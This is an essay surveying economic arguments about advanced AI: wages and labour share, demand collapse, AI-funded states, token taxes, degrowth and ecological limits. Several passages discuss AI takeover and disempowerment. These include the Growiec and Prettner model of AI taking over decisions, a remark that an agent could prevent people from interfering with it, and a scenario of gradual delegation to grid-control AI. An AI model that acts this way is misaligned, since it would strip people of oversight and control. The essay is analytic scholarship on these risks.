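Labour's share of US nonfarm output was 54.1 per cent in early 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to Altiorem's *Modeling Ghost GDP*. This is close to the first row, though much of the remaining output goes to owners of ordinary capital such as buildings. The last row may be far away, judging by Restrepo's figures. He puts the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations per second and one human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so eight billion brains would have at least 80,000 times the capacity of the computers. He also cites an estimate that compute could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations per second, which would make the human share negligible. But an AI system may need much more or much less compute than a brain for the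 same task, so these numbers are a poor guide to timing.

The flat wage in the village is not a forecast either. In an extension of the model, compute also does scientific research and the level of technology multiplies all output, so wages rise with technology even as labour's share of income goes to zero. Growth is faster in this version, but it explodes only if the stock of compute does.

### Could workers end up poorer?

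Restrepo argues that workers as a group cannot end up poorer than they were before AGI. If a small cross-section of them moved to a zone without AGI, they could produce what people used to produce. If this were worth more than their contribution to the AGI economy, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as possible, so workers must earn at least as much in the AGI economy as they would in the zone.

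This applies to total wages, so some workers could lose badly while others gained. It also assumes that nothing is scarce except compute and human skill. If the people in the zone needed farmland or electricity, they would have to outbid data centres for it. Restrepo accepts this but replies that wages and land income combined would still rise, though workers without land could be worse off.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), responding to Restrepo in *Discussion*, find the benefit to workers much less certain. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but people today already work alongside many machines. Some are well paid because machines cannot yet do the expert part of their job, and wages have historically fallen when automation took over the most expert tasks. A worker could therefore lose most of her current salary and still earn more than she would in an economy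 without computers.

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled such a fall in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They rank tasks by complexity and assume that the simplest are automated first. Displaced workers move into the remaining tasks, which pushes wages down. Investment in machines for the automated tasks pushes wages up, because it makes the remaining human tasks relatively scarcer. Wages grow as long as investment keeps up with automation.

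In this model, wages may rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex to automate. If the complexity of human work has a limit and automation reaches it, wages rise at first and then collapse. The collapse can come before full automation if automation advances faster than investment, because too many people then compete for too few tasks. So a long period of rising wages would not rule out a later collapse.

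Restrepo's account of the transition also includes sudden losses. If compute is the main constraint, companies automate gradually and workers have time to move to other work. If compute is plentiful and progress depends on new methods, companies automate each task as soon as they can. A worker may then earn a large premium for the last task that machines cannot do, and lose it suddenly when that task is automated.

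Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute can grow as Restrepo assumes. Annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 per cent in 1994–2003 to 4 per cent in 2015–2018. Better algorithms can compensate. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, but they too eventually reach theoretical limits. Automation can also be feasible long before it is cheaper than human work. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of computer vision which estimated that people would remain cheaper for some tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating them halved every year.

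One of their examples is now out of date. They pointed out that the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar rules, was 16 per cent, while people averaged 62 per cent, and inferred that AI might need vastly more compute to match people on such tasks. About a year later OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent, according to the test's makers, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). This weakens the case for a long delay, although a test score does not show that AI does ordinary jobs more cheaply than people.

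Economists disagree widely about the near future. Wachter and Wachter contrast Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years with the view of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that it will compress decades of scientific progress into years. Turkovic (2026) explains in *Is AI Quietly Contracting the World Economy?* that Acemoglu based his figure on the assumption that companies can profitably automate only about 5 per cent of tasks in the near term. Acemoglu made the estimate in 2024, before AI agents could do a day's work on their own. His estimate does not contradict Restrepo, who describes where the economy ends up and gives no date.

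Thompson and colleagues also object that compute cannot replace some kinds of work at any price. People watch athletes because they care about human effort, so a faster robot would not be a substitute. They concede that growth could continue as long as machines did enough of the other work. But such work matters more for wages than for growth. If people spend a rising share of their income on human company, performance or care as they grow richer, pay for this work could rise with the economy and the labour share need not reach zero. There is good evidence that richer consumers shift their spending towards health care, entertainment and education. Nobody yet knows how much they will pay for a human provider when a machine is better at the job.

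### From abundance to extinction

Restrepo's list of bottleneck work includes decision-making. His model treats it as one more task for compute, but making decisions is also how people keep AI subordinate. Growiec and Prettner (2026) focus on decision-making in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They argue that if AI did every economically valuable task better than people, human decision-makers would be the main brake on growth. They assume growth of 1.75 per cent a year if people keep the important decisions and, in their main example, 30 per cent if AI takes them over.

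Four questions determine the outcome in their account. Let p₁ be the probability that such AI arrives, p₂ that it then takes over decisions, p₃ that its goals are harmful from the start, and p₄ that goals which were good at first go wrong later and stay wrong. The probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment is

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If each probability is one half, the result is about 19 per cent. Growiec and Prettner stress that such values are illustrative, because nobody has good estimates for the separate steps.

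Growiec and Prettner rank the outcomes by human welfare. The best is "cornucopia", in which AI takes over, grows the economy enormously and reliably serves human welfare. Futures in which people keep making the decisions and growth is slower rank next, and extinction ranks last. People in cornucopia can no longer intervene, so AI is not subordinate there. Growiec and Prettner require it to be "corrigible", but they mean that it corrects its own goals as it learns, not that people can correct it.

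Cornucopia comes first because the calculation measures welfare by consumption alone. Someone who thinks self-government is part of a good life could reasonably put the slower futures first. The usual ways of combining people's welfare also conflict. An AI that maximised total wellbeing might create a vast population with barely tolerable lives, one that maximised the average might keep the population small, and one that cared only about the worst-off would redistribute until everyone was equal. Growiec and Prettner conclude that even well-meaning AI could be bad for many people.

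They then ask how much risk of immediate extinction a benevolent planner would accept for a chance of cornucopia. The value of consumption C is

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ),

where θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. They prefer θ = 1.5, which means that welfare can never exceed 2 however rich people become. With 30 per cent growth and a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the planner accepts a risk of at most 0.28 per cent. If θ is 1, welfare has no ceiling and the planner accepts 45 per cent. If θ is 2, the limit is about 0.001 per cent.

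Since people can reasonably disagree about θ, the calculation cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. The answer also depends on the discount rate. In the main example, the planner would accept even certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover, because welfare that far away is given about 0.3 per cent of the weight of welfare today. The results are most useful against the view that the promise of enormous wealth justifies almost any gamble, because it justifies very little risk on the assumptions that Growiec and Prettner consider realistic.

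Their claim that explosive growth requires an AI takeover is open to question, because they assume that every high-level decision has to keep pace with the economy. But by Restrepo's definition, work is a bottleneck only if growth requires more and more of it. A company that doubles its output does not need twice as many decisions about what it is for. If setting and revising goals is supplementary work, people could keep doing it in parliaments, courts and boardrooms while machines made the far more numerous decisions about how to reach those goals. This would keep the machines subordinate only if people could judge the results, unlike the minister who signed allocations she did not understand.

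### If nobody can afford the output

These models assume that someone buys whatever the economy produces. In February 2026, a scenario without this assumption alarmed Wall Street investors. Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026) is written as a memo from June 2028, when American unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent and share prices have fallen 38 per cent from their peak. The firm, which advises investors, calls it "a scenario, not a prediction".

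In the memo, companies lay off office workers and spend part of the savings on AI. One company cuts its wage bill from $100 million to $70 million and raises its AI budget from $5 million to $20 million. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, competing with existing drivers. Displaced workers buy less, companies that sell to them cut costs by buying more AI, and more people lose their jobs, in a loop that Citrini Research describes as having "no natural brake". Borrowers with good credit start to default on their mortgages.

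Economists replied that it has several brakes. Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, accepts that the losers would spend less but points out that cheaper goods leave everyone else with more to spend. The economist Brian Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, argues similarly that one company's lost revenue is another's saving. The trading firm Citadel Securities added that mass automation would push up the price of compute until people were cheaper for some tasks, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. The same comparison of costs keeps wages above zero in Restrepo's model, but it is a strong brake only while compute is scarce.

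Citadel also argued that the scenario requires the owners of AI to spend none of their profits, but demand can fall if they merely spend less than the workers would have. Suppose $100 billion a year moves from wages to profits. If workers would have spent $90 billion of it and owners spend $50 billion, consumer spending falls by $40 billion. But if the owners invest the other $50 billion in chips and data centres, that money becomes income for the people who make and build them, and total spending does not fall. In Citrini Research's story, companies are buying ever more AI, so part of the missing demand should reappear as spending on AI.

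Krugman sees one way AI could cause a recession. The people and companies that lose from it might be so deeply in debt that they have to cut their spending sharply, but he finds no evidence that they are. Citrini Research thinks mortgages could be that debt, since the $13 trillion American mortgage market depends heavily on the incomes of office workers. Regulators could check the facts behind this part of the disagreement.

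In Chen's (2026) formal model, the spiral can either die out or explode, depending on how fast AI improves, how fast companies adopt it and how fast new work for people appears. According to Turkovic, a model by Falk and Tsoukalas goes further, to an extreme in which productivity is boundless and nobody buys anything. For that to happen, the owners would have to stop spending too.

Governments could also step in by cutting interest rates, taxing profits or sending people money, as the United States did during the Covid-19 pandemic. In an online forum discussion of the memo *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, participants mostly agreed that this could work but differed over whether governments would act in time. One noted that a 95 per cent chance of getting it right leaves a 5 per cent chance of disaster.

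In Britain between about 1790 and 1830, output per worker rose quickly while real wages stagnated, a period that economists call Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels. Demand did not collapse and the economy kept growing, but most workers got no share of the growth. This precedent is perhaps more worrying than a collapse, because if AI had the same effect, there might be no crisis to force a government to act.

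An investment bust is a different danger, because it can happen if AI disappoints. Krugman notes that the technology boom of the 1990s caused a recession only when it ended. According to Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, the AI boom now supports demand because companies spend heavily on data centres and equipment, and households that own shares spend some of their gains. Both kinds of spending would fall if investors lost confidence, and financial fragility could make the decline worse.

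A bust would make people poorer, but employers would still need them in the recovery. Slower investment in compute would also postpone what the later rows of the village table describe. However, if bankrupt owners sold their data centres cheaply, companies under pressure to cut costs could automate faster than before. A bust would threaten AI's subordination to people mainly if frightened governments gave up control over AI in return for growth.

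### States that live on AI

A tax on wages cannot raise more than people earn. In the village, it could raise at most half of total output in the first row and a hundredth in the last, so a government that relied on it would have to find another source of income. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) fear a state that lives on AI revenue. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they compare it to an oil state, but they add that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

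This overstates the poverty in oil states. Saudi Arabia and Oman have used oil money to pay for public jobs, subsidies and free health care, and most of their citizens are not destitute, though they lack the power to replace their rulers. Venezuela became desperately poor only after the collapse of the oil income that had once paid for generous social programmes. The Gulf states are better evidence for relative than for absolute disempowerment, because their citizens have an income but little influence.

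Norway remains the exception because its democracy survived its oil wealth. Irwin and colleagues call it a rentier state too, though, and borrow one of their tax methods from it.

AI revenue also differs from oil revenue. Oil stays in the ground, but an AI company can move its profits or headquarters abroad, which gives it more power over the government that taxes it. Oil states sell mostly to foreigners, whereas AI companies may depend on customers at home, who keep some influence as long as they have money to spend. But if AI also replaced soldiers, police and clerks, rulers could neglect people more than any oil state has, so whether a state needs its citizens' obedience may matter more than where its money comes from.

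### Income or influence

Restrepo mentions a universal income and public ownership of compute as ways to share the gains. Others propose taxing the use of AI. All three could keep people out of poverty, but some would protect people's influence better than others.

A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. It would replace lost wages and prevent a collapse in demand, but it gives people nothing they can withhold. A worker can leave if her employer cuts her pay, while someone who lives on a state payment can only complain or vote. In 2016 Alaska's governor halved the dividend residents receive from the state's oil fund, and the state's highest court upheld the cut a year later. A basic income could still help people defend their influence by giving them time and security to organise.

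Irwin and colleagues favour a token tax. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models process, and companies usually charge by the token. A 10 per cent tax on a customer's $1 bill for tokens would bring 10 cents to the government of the customer's country, so countries without AI companies would benefit too. To stop companies from under-reporting, cloud providers would count the tokens independently. If that failed, the government would charge a standard rate for each type of model, and as a last resort inspect the company's systems.

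Irwin and colleagues prefer a tax on tokens to one on computation because a company with a more efficient model would pay less computation tax for replacing the same amount of work. They acknowledge that outsiders cannot yet count tokens reliably, and that companies could avoid a token tax by running open models on their own machines. They also expect resistance from the United States, which threatened tariffs when European countries taxed digital services.

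A larger weakness is that Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. An insurer that replaced its claims staff with AI would buy tokens as a business expense and pay no tax on them, so the tax would do little to make human workers competitive. It would also give the government a reason to encourage AI use, because limiting it would reduce tax revenue. A token tax could protect public services, but it would not preserve the bargaining power that taxpayers have now.

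Public ownership of compute could protect people more, because owners can decide how the compute is used as well as receive the income. How much it protects them depends on who makes those decisions. If the government owns the data centres and pays citizens a dividend, they are in much the same position as people in an oil state, and are secure only if they can remove the government. If each citizen instead holds a voting share that they can't sell, a ruler would have to take control from millions of people.

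Private shares are a weaker substitute because ownership is so unequal. Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, says that 40 per cent of Americans have no meaningful stake in capital markets (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*). Even equal votes would not help owners who, like the minister, could no longer judge what the machines proposed.

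Timing matters for all of these remedies. Thompson and colleagues warn that shareholders of AI companies could gain overwhelming political power, in which case income might no longer depend on what each person or machine contributes. People who want a share of the compute have more to bargain with before shareholders gain that power.

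## The argument from economic growth and ecological limits

Owning compute protects people only if owners keep their income and their say in what companies do. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018), Salvador Pueyo argues that competition could take both away. Pueyo is an ecologist at the University of Barcelona who supports degrowth, the view that rich countries should use less energy and material and give up economic growth as a goal. He described a loss of human influence much like the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* seven years before that paper, but he paid more attention to the planet's physical limits and to what would happen to the rich.

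### Companies selected for growth

In Pueyo's thought experiment, engineers have solved the technical problem of alignment, so AI does what competitive markets reward. Governments create markets and otherwise leave them alone, which is an extreme version of the policies Pueyo calls neoliberal. Technology has advanced so far that few technical obstacles remain.

Nobody in this world has to order an AI system to pursue growth. Companies that happen to grow faster come to make up more of the economy, much as animals that leave more offspring come to make up more of a population. Pueyo draws on economists who think that companies grow mainly by reinvesting their own earnings. For all companies together, these retained earnings are

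RE = F(R, L, K) − wL − (i + d)K − g.

F is the value of what companies produce from natural resources R, labour L and capital K, which includes intelligent machines. F also depends on the state of the environment. Wages are w. For each unit of capital, companies pay i to households in dividends and interest, and lose d as equipment wears out. They pay governments g in taxes, minus any subsidies. A company cannot reinvest money it pays to workers, owners or governments, so selection favours companies that pay less to all of them.

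Suppose two companies each own $200 million of capital and produce $100 million a year. Both spend $50 million on wages, $10 million on replacing equipment and $10 million on taxes. The first pays its investors $15 million and reinvests the remaining $15 million, so its capital grows by 7.5 per cent a year. The second pays its investors nothing and reinvests all $30 million, so its capital grows by 15 per cent. If these rates last for thirty years, the second company will have more than seven times as much capital as the first.

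Pueyo expects machines to replace senior managers and other people who do demanding intellectual work, but he does not assume that human labour disappears. Human bodies consist of common elements that nature recycles, while machines need metals that are becoming scarcer. If this scarcity made machines expensive, companies might keep people for simple tasks. Wages would then fall to what workers need to survive and keep working. AI could also make advertising more persuasive, so that people wanted more goods and accepted longer hours to pay for them.

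Payments to owners would fall towards zero, as in the example. Governments and companies would agree to set taxes at the level needed to serve markets, which would include funding surveillance and policing. With households earning so little, companies would sell mostly to one another, and much of the economy would consist of machines for making more machines. Unlike in Citrini Research's memo, investment by companies would replace household spending, and the economy would keep growing without benefiting anyone.

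Companies would also get more out of each tonne of material, but they would use the savings to expand. Pueyo thinks energy would become the main limit, because with enough of it companies could recover minerals scattered through the environment. Even nuclear fusion would not remove this limit, since the energy people use ends up as heat. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use grew by 30 per cent a year, it would match that sunlight in about 33 years, and the planet would be unbearably hot long before then. GDP could keep growing, for instance through trade in online services, but Pueyo doubts that people would benefit.

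Pueyo's ecological argument matters most for absolute disempowerment. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that if the economy became astronomically large, even a tiny share of it would make people rich. Pueyo replies that this depends on what they need to buy. If the virtual economy grew a thousandfold while harvests stayed the same, and companies wanted farmland for other purposes, a tiny share of total income might not buy enough food. Restrepo's model has the same weakness when land is scarce.

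### Why owners would not be spared

Pueyo compares people who live on the profits of intelligent companies to parasites, which take resources from organisms that process more information than they do. Parasites often die in large numbers and survive as species by reproducing quickly, which investors cannot do. He therefore expects their income to be unstable. Owners might once have earned this income by deciding where to invest, but automated systems were already making between half and two thirds of American share trades when he wrote.

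The comparison leaves out the law. Shareholders can dismiss directors who withhold their dividends, and a government that served markets would presumably enforce that right. Pueyo answers that companies without human owners could outgrow the others without expropriating anyone. But mutual insurers and cooperatives have no outside shareholders, and they have not taken over the economy, partly because they cannot sell shares. A company that promises dividends can raise money from investors and outgrow a rival that depends on its own earnings, so paying owners may be an advantage in the competition Pueyo describes. That advantage would disappear if companies held most of the wealth and could raise all the money they needed from each other.

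Pueyo argues that rich people have reasons to resist change because they can protect themselves from pollution, scarcity and injustice. But he sees hope in the danger that AI would eventually replace owners too, because campaigners could then appeal to their self-interest. He expects this to convince few of them at first, but thinks those few could start a snowball effect.

This hope depends on timing. An investor who expects thirty prosperous years before companies stop paying her may prefer to take the money, and each investor can hope to be among the last to lose out. Pueyo himself warns that the chance to change course could disappear well before superintelligence arrives, as people come to depend on computers everywhere and companies get better at shaping what people want.

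He doubts that minimum rules would be enough, because companies would keep evolving around them, so he would change what selection rewards. One existing scheme he thinks worth considering is the "common good economy", in which companies publish independently checked scores for their social and environmental performance, and customers, banks and governments use the scores to choose whom to deal with. A company that gained business by paying good wages or saving resources would have more to reinvest, and selection would favour it.

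### Whether AI inherits the aim of growth

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) apply this warning to present-day AI in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They work in post-growth economics, a school that thinks rich economies should aim for wellbeing within ecological limits instead of rising GDP. They argue that AI developed to serve an economy is unlikely to be aligned with human wellbeing and a healthy environment if the economy itself is not.

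They are too literal in suggesting that developers would be training AI to "pursue exponential growth as a goal". Developers train language models to predict text, follow instructions and complete tasks, and don't reward them when GDP rises. AI could still end up serving that goal through companies' decisions about which systems to build and what to use them for. Pueyo's selection argument explains how that could happen without anyone intending it.

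Their main remedy is satisficing, which means meeting several thresholds instead of maximising one quantity. An AI system that maximised a city's output might poison its river if the factories added more to output than the fish did. A satisficing system would have to keep the water clean enough and provide enough food, housing and work. A surplus of one could not make up for a shortage of another.

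O'Neill and colleagues take their thresholds from the Doughnut, a diagram by the economist Kate Raworth. Its inner ring marks the minimum people need in areas such as health, education and political voice, and its outer ring marks the most pressure the environment can safely bear. Humanity should live between the two. A single measure of progress would hide the losses in a future that O'Neill and colleagues sketch, in which AI improves health and education but worsens employment and equality, and relieves pressure on land but adds to climate change and water use.

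Meeting all the thresholds at once may not yet be possible. In 2018 O'Neill and colleagues compared about 150 countries and found none that met its people's basic needs at a globally sustainable level of resource use. If it isn't possible, a system told to meet every threshold would have to breach some of them, and if the system chose which, it would be setting people's priorities for them.

Thresholds do not make a powerful agent safe either, because the agent could always make success slightly more certain by acquiring spare resources or, as in Clark's argument about the veto, by preventing people from interfering. O'Neill and colleagues partly address this by preferring tool AI to agentic AI, a preference they also base on concerns about autonomy and meaning.

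They propose capping resources, such as the energy data centres may use or the compute available for AI. Taxes on environmental damage would discourage wasteful uses, but only a cap guarantees a limit on total use. They also propose governing AI as a commons, with many overlapping public bodies making the rules. The core laboratories would become non-profits or be replaced by an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

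Changing a laboratory's legal form may achieve little if competition continues. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and created a profit-seeking arm in 2019 to raise money for compute. This supports O'Neill and colleagues' view that the economic system shapes AI developers, but also shows how hard it is for a single laboratory to resist its pressure. An international laboratory would avoid this problem only if the major powers joined it and could detect secret projects elsewhere.

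O'Neill and colleagues also suggest that advanced AI could help societies distribute goods by need instead of by price. The AI would work out sustainable options, and people would debate them and vote. This would remove the profit motive, but it would make society depend heavily on the AI. Voters might not be able to tell whether it had left out a better option.

### Thirty per cent a year on one planet

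Scientists use nine planetary boundaries to describe how much pressure the environment can bear. They cover the climate, living nature, land, fresh water, nutrients such as nitrogen and phosphorus, synthetic substances, ocean acidity, airborne particles and the ozone layer. The Earth remains stable and resilient within these boundaries. Crossing one raises the risk of large and possibly irreversible damage, but does not automatically lead to collapse.

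Humanity has crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check* (2026). *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) lists climate, living nature, nutrients and synthetic substances in the high-risk zone, and land, fresh water and ocean acidity in a zone of increasing risk. All seven are at their worst recorded levels, and only the ozone layer and airborne particles have improved over the past decade, according to We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026). The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it. They did this without giving up economic growth, which supports the case for caps more than the case against growth.

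Rapid growth driven by AI would make the other boundaries much harder to respect. Growiec and Prettner assumed growth of 30 per cent a year in an economy run by AI. After ten years, output would be about 13.8 times as large (1.3¹⁰). To keep total resource use steady, the economy would have to cut its use of each resource per unit of output by 23 per cent a year, or 93 per cent over the decade. Energy use per unit of world output has fallen by roughly 1 to 2 per cent a year in recent decades.

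Efficiency also tends to increase use, because it makes things cheaper. Economists call this the rebound effect and measure it as the share of the expected saving that is lost. If a new engine should save 100 litres of fuel, but its owner drives further and saves only 60, the rebound is 40 per cent. A rebound above 100 per cent, known as backfire, means that greater efficiency has increased total use.

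Some rebound is indirect. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, gives the example of a household robot whose owner spends the time it saves on travel. AI can also make fossil fuels cheaper. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) cites an industry estimate that AI and other digital technology could cut the cost of producing oil and gas by 10 to 20 per cent, which could increase demand for them.

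Earlier estimates of rebound across a whole economy vary widely. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) cites a long-run figure of 38.3 per cent for innovations in the oil industry and one of 87 per cent for Spain, based on a 5 per cent improvement in efficiency. Since such figures describe small improvements, it makes sense to apply them to each small step towards a large one. If output grows by a factor Y, efficiency improves by a factor e, and the rebound is r, then total resource use is multiplied by

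Y / e^(1−r).

For Y = 13.8, this gives the following results.

| Rebound | Change in resource use if efficiency improves 13.8-fold | Improvement needed to keep use steady |
|---|---|---|
| None | No change | 13.8-fold |
| 38.3% | 2.7 times as much | 70-fold |
| 50% | 3.7 times as much | 190-fold |
| 87% | 9.8 times as much | 580-million-fold |
| 100% | 13.8 times as much | No improvement is enough |

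The row for 87 per cent is absurd as an engineering target and is better read as a sign that efficiency alone would fail. The table may also exaggerate, because part of the rebound is extra growth, some of which may already be included in the 30 per cent growth figure. But even the first row would require a change far faster than any major economy has achieved, so either resource use would rise enormously or something would stop the growth. A binding cap would hold resource use steady whatever the rebound, and growth would then have to come from better efficiency or from activities that use few resources.

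### Growth with falling emissions

Most economists who reject post-growth answer that output can grow without a matching rise in environmental damage. Damage may grow more slowly than output (relative decoupling) or fall while output rises (absolute decoupling). Britain's emissions within its borders roughly halved between 1990 and 2022 while its economy grew by almost 80 per cent, though the improvement is smaller if one counts the emissions from making its imports.

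O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2020 review by the ecologist Helmut Haberl and colleagues, which found that relative decoupling was common but that absolute decoupling was rare and too slow to meet climate goals. The British figures, which both sides can accept, imply that emissions per unit of output fell by about 4 per cent a year. That is enough to reduce total emissions at ordinary rates of growth, but if output grew by 30 per cent a year, emissions would rise by about a quarter every year.

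Carbon emissions are also easier to decouple from economic growth than most other environmental pressures. A country can replace a coal plant with solar panels and keep using as much electricity as before. Farmland and natural habitats may have no equivalent substitute, so falling emissions would not show that growth could continue within all nine planetary boundaries.

AI may speed up the change. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI could reduce annual emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent by 2035, compared with 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes from the electricity that all data centres use. The paper covers three sectors that produce nearly half of global emissions. Better forecasting and management of electricity grids would save 1.8 billion tonnes, mostly by getting more use out of wind and solar power. Shared vehicles and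 cheaper electric cars would save another 0.5 to 0.6 billion.

Substitutes for meat and dairy products account for the remaining 0.9 to 3.0 billion tonnes, and for most of the uncertainty. Stern and colleagues estimated how much AI would improve the price, appeal and availability of each technology, then used adoption curves based on similar products to estimate its market share. On their most optimistic assumptions, alternative proteins reach 27 to 50 per cent of the market, compared with 8 to 14 per cent without AI. These figures show what AI could do if companies and governments used it for this purpose, but Stern warned in LSE's *New study finds AI could reduce global emissions annually* that commercial incentives to do so may be weak.

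Stern and colleagues also left out rebound effects and the use of AI in polluting industries. O'Neill and colleagues report that more than 80 per cent of studies portray AI's environmental effects as positive, but that most of these cover particular applications and omit AI's effects on the economy as a whole.

In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) tried to include those wider effects by adding AI to DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate. In one scenario, AI resembles earlier information technology and growth in income per person settles at 2.1 per cent a year. In the other, it resembles an industrial revolution and growth reaches 4.1 per cent by 2100. Without AI, the model projects 1.8 per cent.

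They assumed that AI applications would save 3 billion tonnes of emissions in 2035, close to the bottom of Stern and colleagues' range. AI still increased total emissions if climate policy stayed weak. In the modest case, it raised annual emissions in 2100 from 61.8 to 76.2 billion tonnes and added 0.1°C of warming. In the transformative case, it raised them to 111.1 billion tonnes and added 0.8°C. To cancel its own emissions in that case, AI would have to cut the carbon intensity of the whole economy by about 90 per cent. A comparable change took Sweden 26 years with effective carbon taxes.

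These results do not support ending growth, however. With weak policy, climate costs cancelled about a fifth of AI's economic gains in the modest case and a quarter in the transformative one, so the average person was still better off. With the best carbon tax, the losses fell to about 4 per cent and 1 per cent of the gains, respectively. Climate policy also made it worthwhile to invest more in AI, because a less damaged economy offered better returns. On this evidence, a strong carbon tax would achieve more than slower growth.

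The model is less reassuring about catastrophes. In its main version, 3°C of warming costs about 3 per cent of output before AI helps people adapt, and damage rises smoothly with further warming. The model doesn't include governments falling or harvests failing so badly that a country breaks down. Ye and colleagues also leave out how income is distributed, and the fastest growth they model is far below 30 per cent. Their results are good evidence about carbon taxes under fairly normal conditions, but we can learn little from them about the futures that worry Pueyo.

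In 2025, the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that existing uses of AI could cut energy-related emissions by about 5 per cent in 2035, according to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025). A later IEA report put the possible energy saving at more than 13 exajoules by 2035, about 3 per cent of the energy that consumers use worldwide, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. But *The IEA Weighs in* adds that faster economic growth from AI could raise energy demand by 0.9 to 2.6 per cent over the same period. If the percentages are comparable, growth could cancel from a third to nearly all of the saving.

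The saving is also uncertain because a lack of digital skills and data is holding the energy sector back, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The agency also warns of rebound effects, for example if people switch from public transport to self-driving cars.

### How ecological breakdown could weaken control

Ecological damage could make people poorer without affecting who controls AI. It would affect control only if it changed how governments and companies make decisions.

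Imagine a country whose electricity grid nearly fails during a heatwave. The operator lets an AI system choose which districts lose power, because people cannot rebalance the grid in seconds. The system performs well, so the operator keeps it for the next emergency. After several bad summers, the emergency is almost constant and the engineers who used to make these choices have retired. The ministry asks the system to manage water and hospital supplies too. Refusing the system's help would have been irresponsible at each point.

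The first steps in this chain are well documented. Environmental pressures are growing, and disasters already strain governments. Floods in Pakistan affected more than 6.9 million people in 2025, according to We Don't Have Time. There is also good evidence that governments take exceptional powers in emergencies and keep some of them. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, kept it in force for almost two years, and then wrote several of its powers into ordinary law. That emergency was not environmental, though, and the powers went to officials rather than AI systems.

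The step from emergency powers to lasting delegation to AI is more speculative. Stern and colleagues note that Google's flood forecasts cover more than 80 countries and can give five days' warning. People still decide whether to evacuate, and the forecasts may even strengthen human control by giving officials time to deliberate. Delegation becomes more likely when decisions have to be made very fast, as on the imagined grid.

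O'Neill and colleagues also suggest that misinformation produced by AI weakens institutions, which then oversee AI less well. The second step is plausible, because regulators need money, expertise and public trust. But environmental danger can also build institutions. Dutch farmers and landowners formed water boards in the Middle Ages to maintain their dykes. The boards still exist and are among the country's oldest representative bodies. Slow, shared dangers may encourage cooperation more than sudden disasters that hit some groups much harder than others.

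Breakdown could also hold back AI. Data centres need reliable electricity and cooling, and a small number of factories make the most advanced chips. An ecological crisis might reduce both what AI can do and what institutions can control, the two sides of the gap that Sienicki and Sienicki describe. People would lose control if institutions failed while the data centres kept running, which could happen if governments protected computing as essential infrastructure and cut spending elsewhere.

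### Whether a slower society would cope better

Pueyo thinks weaker competition would slow technological change and make it more manageable. A slower economy would give legislators, courts and schools more time to adapt to each new system. The opposite view is that a slower economy would make them less able to adapt, because governments need tax revenue to pay for inspectors, researchers and support for displaced workers. The economist Benjamin Friedman argued in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005) that people whose living standards are rising tend to become more tolerant and more committed to democracy. When total income stops growing, one group can gain only if another loses, and voters may turn to leaders who promise to protect their share.

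Post-growth economists want rich countries to slow their economies deliberately while redistributing income and guaranteeing jobs or basic services. The difference between this and a recession may matter politically. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2016) studied elections in 20 democracies since 1870 and found that far-right parties' share of the vote rose by about 30 per cent on average after financial crises, with no comparable effect after ordinary recessions. This suggests that a sudden crash does more political damage than slow growth, but no rich democracy has tried decades of planned zero growth, so there is no direct evidence of how voters would react.

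Rivalry between countries is a harder problem. Rich democracies that gave up growth could fall behind others, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that the same could happen to countries that limit AI. O'Neill and colleagues would propose international governance of AI in response, but a country with a shrinking share of the world economy would have less influence in the negotiations.

Capping AI's use of energy and compute would avoid part of this dispute, because a government could slow AI while the rest of the economy grew. The Montreal Protocol similarly restricted ozone-depleting chemicals without restricting industry as a whole. But the chemical companies had substitutes to sell, and a country that limits compute may have nothing to replace what it gives up.

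## The argument that new ideas of a good life could keep AI in service

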